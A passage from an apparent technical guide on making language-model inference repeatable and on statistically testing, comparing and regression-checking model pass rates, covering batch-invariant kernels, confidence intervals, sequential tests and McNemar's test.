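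Attention is harder because the sums grow with the length of the text, and a single processor would take too long to compute them for a long text. The usual method splits the sum into as many equal parts as it takes to keep the GPU busy, so the split depends on the load. For example, 1,000 earlier tokens might be split into four parts of 250. Thinking Machines Lab fixed the size of the parts, so 1,000 tokens are always split into three parts of 256 and one of 232.

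With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman completions were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the default kernels, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version, and 42 seconds after an improvement to attention.

Two widely used open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have since added modes based on this idea. vLLM's documentation page on *batch invariance* warns that the guarantee does not yet cover multi-GPU sums whose size is not a multiple of 16 bytes. An older version of the page listed the models that vLLM's developers had validated and said others might also work.

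### Testing and proving determinism

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested whether these modes are enough to make answers repeatable. A server varies more than the batch size. It may process a long prompt all at once or in chunks. It processes a prompt's tokens in parallel (prefill) and then generates new tokens one by one (decode), so the same token can go through different kernels depending on whether the user supplied it or the model wrote it. The server also caches intermediate results and may reuse them if another request begins with the same words.

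Qin and colleagues varied each of these in turn and checked whether the next-token scores stayed bit-for-bit identical. On Llama3.1-8B, vLLM's mode passed every comparison, and so did SGLang's with the FA3 attention kernel, which both programs use by default. With the Triton kernel, only 3 of SGLang's 384 comparisons between prefill and decode matched. The table shows how many comparisons matched on Gemma3-4B, where results were worse.

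| Program and attention kernel | Different batches | Prompt in chunks | Prefill against decode | Reused beginning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default mode | 70 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FA3 | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FA3 | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
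| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |

This is partly because some layers of Gemma attend only to a limited stretch of preceding text. The longest text in the batch determines whether FA3 applies that limit, which also changes how FA3 divides the work. *Detent* (2026) describes the same weakness more generally. Even if each kernel adds in a fixed order, the server may choose the kernel or its settings based on the batch.

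These results don't mean that users would see different text in most of these cases, because the prompts were random sequences of tokens and a difference in the last bit seldom changes the top token. Qin and colleagues say that a mismatch need not be a bug. But a mismatch matters to a tester who compares the scores exactly or treats any difference as evidence that the code has changed.

They also supply the definition that had been missing. Take a request $r$ in some run $T$ of the server, and let $\text{view}_r(T)$ be the list of what the request received at each step, meaning the scores and the chosen token. An inference system is deterministic if, for any two runs with the same configuration and any two requests with the same prompt and the same initial state of the sampler,

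$$\text{view}_{r_1}(T_1) \preceq \text{view}_{r_2}(T_2) \quad\text{or}\quad \text{view}_{r_2}(T_2) \preceq \text{view}_{r_1}(T_1)$$

where $\preceq$ means "is the beginning of" and the scores must agree bit for bit. The definition speaks of beginnings because one run may have stopped earlier than the other. It doesn't mention batches, chunks or caches, so it covers whatever a server might vary, including tricks that nobody has invented yet. The configuration includes the weights, the number format, the software and the hardware, and the definition promises nothing if any of those change.

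Vosti is a serving program that Qin and colleagues wrote to meet this definition, with a machine-checked proof in two parts. The first part, on the scheduler and the cache, treats each kernel as an unknown function of a single request's data and shows that the scores at every step depend only on that request's own tokens. Its central claim, proved by induction over the steps, is that every cached value equals the value the server would get by recomputing it. In the second part, on the kernels, an automatic checker compares two uses of the same kernel, say with one request and with many, and proves that the row of interest goes through the same operations in the same order.

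The proof of the first part is about 65,000 lines long, for a program of 14,000 lines. It still relies on unverified components, including the compiler and the GPU, and it assumes without checking that no value in the attention step overflows to infinity. Vosti's outputs also matched in all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. So far it works only on a single GPU. Determinism doesn't imply correctness, since a program that always returned zeros would also satisfy the definition.

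### Repeatability at lower cost

Vosti generates tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but it is slower than the default modes and SGLang's deterministic mode. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode reduces throughput (tokens per second) by 24% to 36% when the server has a large backlog of work. The mode also applies to every request at once. In one test, a server handled 11 requests at 931 tokens per second, but throughput fell to about 415 when one request needed a repeatable answer, because all 11 then had to use the slow kernels.

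Two systems avoid this by relying on a weaker property that most fast kernels already have. If the batch size stays the same, a request's result doesn't depend on its position in the batch or on what the other requests contain.

Gond and colleagues' system, LLM-42, first generates tokens in the ordinary way and then checks them. The check runs a fixed number of recent tokens through the model again in a batch of fixed size, which is efficient because the tokens already exist and the GPU can process them in parallel. If the check yields the same tokens, the server releases them to the user. If not, the server keeps the check's token at the first difference, discards everything after it and continues from there. The server also replaces the cached values with those from the check, because small differences in the cache could affect later tokens. LLM-42 does this only for requests that require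 repeatability. In the test with 11 requests, throughput was 911 tokens per second.

Zhao and colleagues' system, CORUN, uses fixed batch sizes. It processes each prompt on its own, then generates tokens in batches of 256, filling empty places with dummy requests. In their tests, its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of vLLM's batch-invariant mode, which lost up to 74% of normal throughput. The dummy requests make CORUN a poor choice for a server with little traffic. With a single real request, it was slower than the batch-invariant mode when the batch had more than 64 places. *BlockLock* (2026), which also keeps the batch shape constant, reports latency 5.4% to 6.9% above standard vLLM in batches of four.

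It is less clear whether LLM-42 or CORUN is better when every request needs a repeatable answer, as in a test suite. Gond and colleagues report that LLM-42 still beats SGLang's deterministic mode in this case on all but one of their workloads. Zhao and colleagues found LLM-42 slower than both CORUN and vLLM's batch-invariant mode. The two groups used different models and baselines, and each group's own system came out ahead in its comparison. A team that can leave a large test suite running overnight may not need either system, because it can use the slow built-in modes.

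### Models that route tokens to experts

Many large models contain sets of alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. This creates two more ways for an answer to vary. The first is again due to rounding. If the router scores two experts almost equally, a change in the last digit can send the token to a different one, which changes the rest of the calculation. Zhao and colleagues suspect this is why LLM-42 had to discard 45% of its tokens on a model with experts, compared with 24% on a similarly sized model without them.

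The second cause of variation would exist even with perfect arithmetic. In some designs, each expert accepts only a limited number of tokens per batch. Karvonen and colleagues explain that the experts a token gets can then depend on what other people's requests contain. Fixing the order of addition doesn't remove this dependence, so the designer has to change the routing rule. Not every model with experts has such a limit. The Qwen model in the Feynman experiment uses experts, and its answers still became identical.

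### What a repeatable answer is worth

For a tester, the main benefit of repeatable answers is that failures can be reproduced. If a model produces a broken tool call, a developer can send the same request with the same seed and get the same broken call, even if the load on the server has changed. Gond and colleagues add that some bugs in serving software appear only with certain batches, and are hard to isolate when the output varies even without a bug.

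Repeatability also lets a team use exact comparison as a test oracle. If they rewrite the code around a model without intending to change its behaviour, they can store the old outputs and require the new ones to match. This test is too strict for most other purposes, because a new GPU or compiler can change the bits without making anything worse, and a better checkpoint should change the answers.

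If the hardware or software differs, testers can compare outputs statistically. To check whether a company runs a model as advertised, Karvonen and colleagues regenerate each token with a trusted copy of the model and the same seed. More than 98% of tokens match, even though the scores differ slightly. When a token doesn't match, they measure how far its score plus random number falls below that of the token the trusted copy chose. Real faults cause larger gaps than rounding does. With 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly distinguished the advertised model from a copy with weights compressed to 4 bits.

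Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, object to making determinism the norm. They argue that a language model defines a probability distribution over all possible answers, and a test that looks at one answer per prompt misses most of that distribution. A harmful reply that appears in 2% of samples may never appear under greedy decoding, but a product that samples its answers will give it to about one in 50 users who enter that prompt. A repeatable answer to one prompt also doesn't show how the model will respond if the user words the question differently.

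To support this, they tested 17 models on four language tasks, using the original questions and several kinds of rewording. They compared one greedy answer with a majority vote over ten sampled ones, and calculated what share of the original accuracy remained after rewording. Claude kept 79% to 82% with greedy decoding and 85% to 91% with the vote. The comparison is uneven because the vote uses ten answers instead of one, and voting is a well-known way to improve accuracy. It doesn't show that a single sampled answer would keep more of its accuracy than a greedy one.

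The objection is right about testing with greedy decoding, but it applies less to deterministic servers. With a batch-invariant server, a tester can still sample at the temperature users will get, using seeds 1 to 100, and see how the answers vary. If seed 37 produces something harmful, the tester can reproduce it exactly. Joshi and colleagues accept that deterministic modes are indispensable for debugging and regression testing, so the practical disagreement is smaller than their paper's tone suggests.

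A repeatable result may still rest on an arbitrary choice. If a team fixes the GPU, the software and the order of addition, each near-tie is always resolved the same way, but another equally reasonable setup would resolve some of them differently. The 12 configurations that Yuan and colleagues tested would still give different scores even if each were perfectly repeatable. Always training with seed 42 has the same drawback. For published scores, Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the mean accuracy, average answer length and error bars from several sampled runs. They recommend FP32 for anyone who can do only one greedy run.

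### What to pin and record

Before relying on a deterministic mode, a team should test it with its own model and attention kernel, since a mode that passes on Llama can fail on Gemma. It can send one prompt alone, in a full batch, in chunks and with a warm cache, and compare the scores bit for bit. After that, it should keep the following fixed and store them with every result:

- a checksum of the weights, and the exact tokens that went into the model, including any hidden instructions
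- for a hosted model, the version name, the date and any fingerprint the provider returns, because providers sometimes update models silently
- the number format of the weights, the arithmetic and the cache
- the type and number of GPUs, and how the model is divided among them
- the versions of the serving program, the GPU libraries and the compiler, together with the attention kernel and whether the deterministic mode was on
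- the largest allowed batch, the chunk size, and whether requests could reuse each other's cached beginnings
- the temperature, any limit on which tokens the sampler may draw, the maximum length, and the seed of each request
- the output as tokens, with the probabilities of the top two at each step, so that when two runs part ways somebody can see whether it was a near-tie

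## Turning a pass-or-fail test into a test of a pass rate

A product that samples its answers gives different users different answers, even on a server with perfectly repeatable arithmetic. A test of it therefore has a pass rate, the probability that the product passes on one run, rather than a single true result. Huo and colleagues want testing tools to support "distributional assertions", which check how results are spread over repeated runs. The simplest such assertion is that the pass rate is high enough.

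A single run is weak evidence about a pass rate, and a large suite makes this worse. Suppose a suite has 500 independent tests and the model passes each one 99% of the time. All 500 tests pass in only about 0.7% of runs ($0.99^{500}$), so a team that releases only on a clean run would almost never release. To get a clean run 95% of the time, each test could fail only about once in 10,000 runs.

Giving a flaky test three tries, as Google does, would solve this problem, because the same suite would then pass 99.95% of the time. But the retries also lower the standard without anyone deciding what the new one should be. A model that is wrong half the time would pass in 87.5% of cases, and one that is wrong a fifth of the time would pass in 99.2%.

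### Choosing the number of runs

If the runs are independent and the pass rate $p$ stays the same, the number of passes in $n$ runs follows a binomial distribution:

$$P(k \text{ passes}) = \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

To plan a test, the team first sets the required pass rate, say 95%. Passing a system at or below that rate is a miss. The team then picks a somewhat higher rate, say 97%, at which a system clearly deserves to pass. Failing such a system is a false alarm. The two rates have to differ because telling 95% from 95.01% would take an enormous number of runs. Finally, the team decides how often it will tolerate each error and calculates how many runs it needs and how many failures to allow.

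The plan that needs the fewest runs allows no failures. A model with a pass rate of exactly 95% passes all $n$ runs with probability $0.95^n$, which first drops below 5% at $n = 59$. So 59 runs without a failure are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the pass rate is above 95%. But this plan also rejects most models with a true pass rate of 97%, which meet the requirement but pass all 59 runs with probability $0.97^{59}$, or about 17%.

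Allowing a few failures helps, but the team needs more runs to keep the probability of a miss at 5%:

| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Chance that a 97% model passes | Chance that a 99% model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 17% | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 23% | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 28% | 87% |
| 5 | 208 | 41% | 98% |
| 10 | 336 | 57% | 99.9% |

For other cases, a normal approximation gives the number of runs. With required rate $p_0$, good rate $p_1$, and a miss probability of 5% and a false-alarm probability of 10%,

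$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 1.282\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

For 95% and 97%, this comes to about 830 runs, with 31 failures allowed. The number is large mainly because the two rates are so close. If the team only needs a model with a 99% pass rate to pass, 153 runs with three failures allowed are enough.

### Intervals that hold near 0 and 1

Often a team wants to report a pass rate with its uncertainty, without fixing a threshold first. The usual 95% interval takes the observed rate $\hat{p}$ and adds and subtracts

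$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends such intervals for evaluations with many questions. They rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results is roughly normally distributed. But if a model passes 20 runs out of 20, the expression under the root is zero and the interval shrinks to exactly 100%, even though 20 passes don't rule out a lower pass rate.

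Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals contain the true pass rate. They drew true pass rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and simulated 80,000 small evaluations. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. Resampling the data also gave intervals that were too narrow. It can't help when the result is 20 passes out of 20, because every resample also has 20 passes.

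The Wilson interval avoids the collapse with a small change. The usual interval computes the spread from the observed rate. Wilson's contains every true rate $p$ for which the observation would be unsurprising:

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Solving this for $p$ gives an interval from 83.9% to 100% for 20 passes out of 20. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either this interval or a Bayesian one that starts by treating all pass rates as equally likely, which gives 83.9% to 99.9% here. They find the Clopper–Pearson interval wider than necessary. It uses the binomial distribution exactly, and it contains the true pass rate at least as often as its stated confidence level. I would still consider it for a release decision, because a team that has promised 95% confidence may prefer an interval that is too wide to one that is too narrow.

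The usual interval can be unreliable when failures are rare, even with many runs. Three failures in 1,000 runs give a failure rate of 0.3% plus or minus 0.34 percentage points, so the interval includes negative rates. The Wilson interval is 0.1% to 0.9%.

**The rule of three.** When there are no failures at all, one can find the upper limit without a computer. Let $q$ be the failure rate. The largest $q$ that still has a 5% chance of producing $n$ clean runs satisfies

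$$(1-q)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms, and using $\ln(1-q) \approx -q$ for small $q$, gives

$$q \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 300 runs produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. With 3,000 such runs, it is about 0.1%. Joshi and colleagues imagine a harmful reply that appears in 2% of samples. A test of 100 samples would miss it 13% of the time, consistent with the 3% upper bound for 100 samples without a failure.

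### Pass, fail or not enough evidence

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing agents, uses the Wilson interval for the pass rate to give one of three verdicts. A system passes if the whole interval lies at or above the required rate and fails if the whole interval lies below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. Suppose the required rate is 85% and an agent passes 90% of its runs. The interval is 78.6% to 95.7% after 50 runs and 82.6% to 94.5% after 100, so the result is inconclusive in both cases. After 200 runs, the interval is 85.1% to 93.4%, and the agent just passes.

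The team has to decide beforehand what an inconclusive result means for a release. If an inconclusive result doesn't block the release, the team can easily avoid a failure by running fewer tests.

Large test suites can still produce false alarms even when every test is repeated. If each of 500 tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, an acceptable system will set off about 25 of them. Bhardwaj uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sorts the tests' p-values from smallest to largest. Each p-value is the probability of at least as many failures as observed if the system only just met the requirement. The correction compares the first p-value with 0.05/500, the second with 0.05/499, and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. The chance of even one false alarm in the whole suite is then at most 5%.

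This makes real failures harder to establish. With a required pass rate of 95% and 20 runs per test, four failed runs are enough to fail a single test, but in a suite of 500 tests, the first test to fail must have seven. Pooling all the results into one average takes less compute, but if one of the 500 tests goes from always passing to always failing, the average falls by only 0.2 percentage points.

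### Stopping early

It is wasteful to finish 830 runs when the first 20 have produced ten failures. The statistician Abraham Wald solved this problem for factory inspection in the 1940s, with a test that updates a running tally after every run. For required and good rates of 95% and 97%, the tally is

$$\Lambda = (\text{passes}) \times \ln\frac{0.95}{0.97} + (\text{failures}) \times \ln\frac{0.05}{0.03}$$

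The tally is the logarithm of how much more likely the results are at a 95% pass rate than at a 97% pass rate. Each pass lowers it by 0.021 and each failure raises it by 0.51, so one failure cancels about 25 passes. With miss probability $\beta$ and false-alarm probability $\alpha$, the system passes when the tally falls to $\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$ and fails when it rises to $\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}$. If $\beta$ is 5% and $\alpha$ is 10%, those limits are −2.89 and 2.25.

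A model passes after 139 runs without a failure, and each failure adds about 25 more runs. Five failures in the first 19 runs fail it. A model with a true pass rate of 97% needs about 490 runs on average and one at 95% about 350, compared with 830 for the fixed plan. Testing ends much sooner for models far from the requirement, and one at 80% fails after about 26 runs. Models near 96% take the longest, about 610 runs on average and occasionally far more, so the team should set a maximum number of runs.

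Bhardwaj's example distinguishes an agent that passes 90% of the time from one that passes 80%, with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 10% miss rate. Bhardwaj reports an average of 52 runs for the good agent and 34 for the bad one, but Wald's formulas give about 54 for both. That is roughly half the 100 or so runs needed by a test with a fixed number of runs.

Testers often compute an ordinary 95% interval after every few runs and stop as soon as it looks good. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this is wrong because the 95% holds only for a number of runs chosen in advance. Each extra check gives the interval another chance to miss the true value. The paper instead uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals built so that, with 95% probability, all of them contain the true value. The tester can then stop at any time and the 95% still holds.

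*CELEUS* (2026) builds its guarantee from e-processes, which are easiest to understand as betting. A bettor starts with one unit of money and bets on each run against the claim that the pass rate is 95% or less. The bets are set up so that, if the claim is true, the money doesn't grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 units is then at most 1 in 20, so the claim can be rejected if the money reaches 20 units, however many runs that takes.

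A bettor who stakes everything on a pass each time multiplies the money by 1/0.95 after a pass and loses it all at the first failure. The money first reaches 20 units after 59 straight passes, so the zero-failure plan is equivalent to this bet. A more careful bettor, who multiplies the money by 0.97/0.95 after a pass and by 0.03/0.05 after a failure, needs 144 straight passes to reach 20 units but can continue after a failure.

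### Why more repeats cannot replace more prompts

The runs so far all repeat one test with one prompt. A claim about a whole task, such as answering tax questions, also depends on which prompts the team chose. If a model always fails on 5% of tax questions and always succeeds on the rest, running one randomly chosen question 1,000 times has only a 5% chance of finding a failure. Running 59 different randomly chosen questions once each raises that chance to 95%.

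Let prompt $i$ have pass rate $p_i$, and suppose the team runs each of $n$ prompts $K$ times. The variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{K}\right)$$

The first term comes from the choice of prompts and the second from random sampling on each prompt. This is the same split as for training runs and test items, except that the checkpoint is now fixed. Increasing $K$ shrinks only the second term, while increasing $n$ shrinks both.

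Miller works through a case in which the pass rates of the prompts are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The two variances are then 1/12 and 1/6, so running each prompt twice reduces the total variance by a third, four times by half, and no number of repeats by more than two thirds. For a budget of 1,000 runs, that gives:

| Prompts | Runs of each | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 points |
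| 333 | 3 | 2.0 points |
| 100 | 10 | 3.2 points |
| 10 | 100 | 9.2 points |

With 100 prompts, the measured pass rate has a standard error of 2.9 points even with unlimited repeats. If prompts are easy to get, a team should generally run many of them once. It still needs to repeat some of them a few times to distinguish a model that always fails the same half of its prompts from one that fails every prompt half the time. More prompts help only if they resemble what users ask.

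Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticises evaluations that rerun the same questions several times and report only the spread of the scores. Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, computes its confidence intervals this way. Suppose one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right, another gets 52, and each gives the same answers on every rerun, so the reruns show no spread. The number right would still have a standard deviation of about five on a fresh set of 100 questions, so a lead of two is little evidence that the second model is better.

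Wang also shows that the spread between a few total scores gives a poor estimate of the repeat noise. An estimate built from the variance on each question, like the one Jordan used for training runs, is better. For five runs of 100 coin-flip questions, the estimate from total scores has about 500 times the variance of the per-question estimate. Repeats are more useful for comparing two models on the same prompts, because much of the variation in prompt difficulty then cancels out.

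Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 (greedy decoding) to eliminate the repeat noise. If true-or-false questions have pass rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, greedy decoding turns each pass rate above one half into a certain pass and each one below it into a certain failure. The variance between questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance for a single sampled run, so the score becomes repeatable but no more precise. If the pass rates instead run from one third to 1, the average score also changes, from 67% to 75%. For single-token answers, Miller suggests using the model's probability of giving the correct token. That probability is the pass rate, so no sampling is necessary.

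Some tests concern one specific prompt rather than a sample of prompts. A regulator may require a correct answer to a particular question, or a customer may have reported a particular failure. Wang compares this to a driving theory test whose questions are public. Only the repeat noise matters in these cases, so the test should run the prompt many times.

### Prompts that come in groups

Testers often create ten prompts by rewording one, or ask several questions about the same document. If the model misreads the document, it may get all of the questions wrong, so they are worth less than the same number of unrelated questions. For groups of $m$ prompts whose results have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of

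$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With ten rewordings and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so 100 such prompts carry about as much information as 18 independent ones.

Miller gives a formula for groups of unequal size, which adds the products of deviations for every pair of prompts in the same group to the ordinary variance. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the formula gives a standard error 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the questions provide about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. The factor is 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, where groups are small.

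With few groups, this correction isn't enough. Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped questions and found that only a Bayesian model of the groups gave correct coverage at all sample sizes. The model assumes that each group's pass rate varies around an overall rate, and it estimates both the overall rate and the amount of variation. Repeated runs of one prompt are also a group, so treating 100 prompts run ten times each as 1,000 independent results gives error bars that are too small.

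### When the judge makes mistakes

If a second model judges the answers, the team measures how often that judge approves. Suppose the judge wrongly fails a share $f$ of good answers and wrongly passes a share $m$ of bad ones. The observed pass rate is then

$$p_{\text{obs}} = p(1-f) + (1-p)m$$

With $f = 3\%$, a perfect model appears to pass 97% of the time and has a 17% chance of passing the 59-run plan. More runs make the estimate more precise but do not reduce its bias. Bhardwaj treats the agent and a random judge as one random process, which accounts for the judge's inconsistency but not for a consistent bias.

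If the team knows the two error rates, it can reverse the formula:

$$p = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - m}{1 - f - m}$$

To estimate the judge's error rates, people have to label a sample of the judged answers, and that sample needs enough bad answers. If the judge wrongly passed 10 of 50 bad answers, its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%. Auditing is worth the effort, as the human audit of refusals by Chang and colleagues cut the measured failure rate nearly in half.

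Error rates can be much higher when the judge also has to operate the software it is testing. In *ARIA*, Azevedo, Lima and Faria (2026) used several language-model agents to test a car's screen menus. The agents reached a verdict in 28 of 30 scenarios. They caught all five known defects but also reported faults in 8 of the 23 scenarios that worked. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, catching five out of five defects only shows a detection rate above 55%.

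Azevedo and colleagues automatically rerun every reported fault with a stronger model, and without this step the false-alarm rate was 52.6%. Rechecking only the failures is a sensible way to save money, but it cannot catch defects that the first model missed. To estimate how often the first model misses a defect, the team would also have to recheck a random sample of the passes.

In *On the Soundness and Consistency of LLM Agents for Executing Test Cases*, Salva and Taguelmimt (2025) let language models carry out test instructions such as "click on this link" on websites. Ambiguous instructions and mistakes by the models led to false failures, and repeating a test could change its verdict. Their program checks before each step whether the necessary button or link is there, and afterwards whether the page changed. If either check fails, the verdict is inconclusive, so an agent's navigation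 error doesn't count as a website failure. The largest of the eight models they tried, with 70 billion parameters, was consistent above the "3-sigma" level of industrial quality control, a level that by the usual convention allows about 67 defects per 1,000.

### Right once or right every time

Two common scores summarise $k$ tries at the same prompt. Researchers write pass@$k$ for the probability that at least one try succeeds, and pass$^k$ for the probability that all of them do:

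$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

With a pass rate of 50%, the chance that at least one of four tries passes is 94%, and the chance that all four pass is 6%. If $c$ of $n$ recorded runs passed, the team can estimate pass$^k$, the chance that all $k$ tries pass, without bias as $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. This is the share of all groups of $k$ recorded runs in which every run passed.

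The first score makes sense if something can reliably pick out the successful try, such as tests that check several candidate programs. If users see unfiltered output, the second score is closer to their experience. An attacker seeking a harmful answer can try repeatedly, so the first formula applies. A reply that appears in 2% of samples has an 87% chance of appearing at least once in 100 tries.

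The average pass rate doesn't determine pass$^k$ for a set of prompts. If a model passes every prompt 97% of the time, pass$^4$ is 89%. If it always passes 97 prompts out of 100 and always fails the other three, pass$^4$ is 97%.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around this distinction in *Humanity's First Exam*. It has 544 easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues started from questions that people find simple but that at least one of five strong models had got wrong at least once in four tries, and then tested 18 models.

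The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also used a strict score, which counts a family as passed only if the model answers all of its variants correctly on repeated tries. The five models averaged 85.8% on the strict score, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five reached 100% on the lenient score, which requires only one success in four. Among the 18 models, the gap between the strict and lenient scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

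The strict score would be even lower if mistakes fell at random. Passing a family requires all 16 answers to be right, from four tries at each of four variants, so a model that got each answer right 97% of the time independently would pass only 61% of families. The failures must therefore be concentrated in certain families, which developers can examine. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

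Kelly and colleagues selected questions that had already caused an error, so the results don't show how often these models fail on everyday questions. The benchmark is also fairly small for ranking models. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the benchmark's confidence intervals come from resampling whole families, which is the right method for grouped questions. With 136 families, a score of 86% has a margin of error of about six points either way.

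A difference of a few percent matters more when a model takes many steps. Huo and colleagues note that agents fixing software problems often take more than 40 steps. If each step independently succeeds 97% of the time and a single bad step ruins the task, about 30% of 40-step tasks succeed. Real agents can sometimes notice and repair a mistake, so it is better to measure the pass rate of the whole task than to calculate it from the steps.

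### When one failure should still fail the test

Some requirements must be met 100% of the time, so a single failure is conclusive. If ordinary code is supposed to stop an agent from deleting files without permission, one file deleted without permission proves that the code has a bug, whatever the model's pass rate. The same is true of an output format that the sampling code enforces, or an exact comparison on a server that is guaranteed to return identical results. Retrying a failed test in these cases would only hide the bug.

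A team may also decide that one confirmed case of serious harm should stop a release, even if the model causes it. Someone should read the failing answer first, because otherwise a judge with a 3% error rate will stop nearly every release. A clean result is much weaker evidence than a failure. After 3,000 clean runs, the failure rate could still be 0.1%, which would mean 1,000 failures in a million requests. To show by testing alone that the rate is below one in a million, the team would need about three million clean runs. For such a requirement, it is usually better to block the harmful action with ordinary code and require that code to pass every test.

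## Checking a new version for regressions

Engineers usually take a newly failing test to mean that a change broke something, which assumes that the old version would have passed again. Suppose a team runs the same model twice on 1,000 prompts, and it passes each prompt 95% of the time. About 48 prompts will pass the first time and fail the second ($1{,}000 \times 0.95 \times 0.05$), and about 48 will do the opposite. If the team counted each new failure as a regression, it would report about 48 regressions even though the model had not changed.

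### Running the old version against itself

The remedy starts with running the old version twice and counting how many results change. If prompt $i$ has pass rate $p_i$, the expected share of changed results, or flips, is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} 2p_i(1-p_i)$$

*When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) reports how often results flip when the model itself hasn't changed. The test ran Llama-3.1 8B, an open language model, on 25,282 benchmark questions, using greedy decoding to avoid random sampling. Repeating the same command flipped 1.3% of the results, about 330 questions. Switching to other serving software, to one GPU instead of eight, or to an older type of GPU flipped 2.4% to 2.8%. Accuracy stayed within 0.15 points of the original in every case.

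Sampling makes the rate much higher. On one of these benchmarks, a temperature of 0.3 flipped about 20% of results. Greedy decoding on a deterministic server reduces the background rate to zero, but the new version's slightly different numbers can still change the outcome of near-ties either way, so a single flip is still weak evidence of a regression.

The two runs of the old version should differ in every condition that will differ between the old and new versions' runs, such as the day and the server load. Otherwise the measured background rate will be too low.

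### Counting flips in both directions

Now suppose the team runs 1,000 prompts once on each version and gets these results:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 840 | 60 |
| **Old version wrong** | 40 | 60 |

Accuracy has fallen from 90% to 88%. Only the 100 prompts whose results changed help to decide whether the fall is real, because the versions agree on the other 900. If the versions were equally good, each change would be equally likely to go either way, so we need to check whether a fair coin tossed 100 times could plausibly land 60 to 40.

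The statistician Quinn McNemar published a test for this in 1947. With $b$ flips from right to wrong and $c$ from wrong to right, the statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(60-40)^2}{100} = 4$$

For equally good versions, it approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, which exceeds 4 about 4.6% of the time. The exact form of the test uses the coin directly:

$$P(X \ge 60) = \sum_{k=60}^{100}\binom{100}{k}\frac{1}{2^{100}} \approx 2.8\%$$

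Doubling this to allow for equally lopsided results in the other direction gives 5.7%. The result is therefore significant at the usual 5% level under the approximate form but not under the exact form, because the approximation treats a whole number of flips as if it could take any value.

The tester shouldn't care much which side of the line the result falls on. Kübler and colleagues recommend the exact test in its one-sided form, since a team checking for regressions only worries about a fall. That gives 2.8%, which is a fair reason to raise an alarm if the team chose the one-sided test before seeing the results. A 95% interval is more informative:

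$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The confidence interval runs from almost no drop to a drop of 4 percentage points. The new version is probably somewhat worse, and the team needs to test more prompts to find out by how much. If another 1,000 prompts split the same way, only the old version would succeed on 120 prompts in total and only the new version on 80, and the two-sided exact test would give a p-value of about 0.6%.

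The test doesn't identify which prompts got worse. If about 95 prompts also flip between two runs of the old version, most of the 60 new failures are prompts that the old version sometimes fails too, and developers who try to fix all 60 will waste most of their time. To find the prompts that did get worse, the team can rerun each of the 60 prompts ten times on both versions. A prompt that passes nine times on the old version and twice on the new one has almost certainly got worse. The original runs shouldn't count, because the team picked these prompts for passing on the old version and failing on the new one in those runs.

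### Why both versions should get the same prompts

A team could instead give each version its own random sample of prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85% at the two-sided 5% level, each version would need

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.90\times 0.10 + 0.85\times 0.15)}{0.05^2} \approx 680$$

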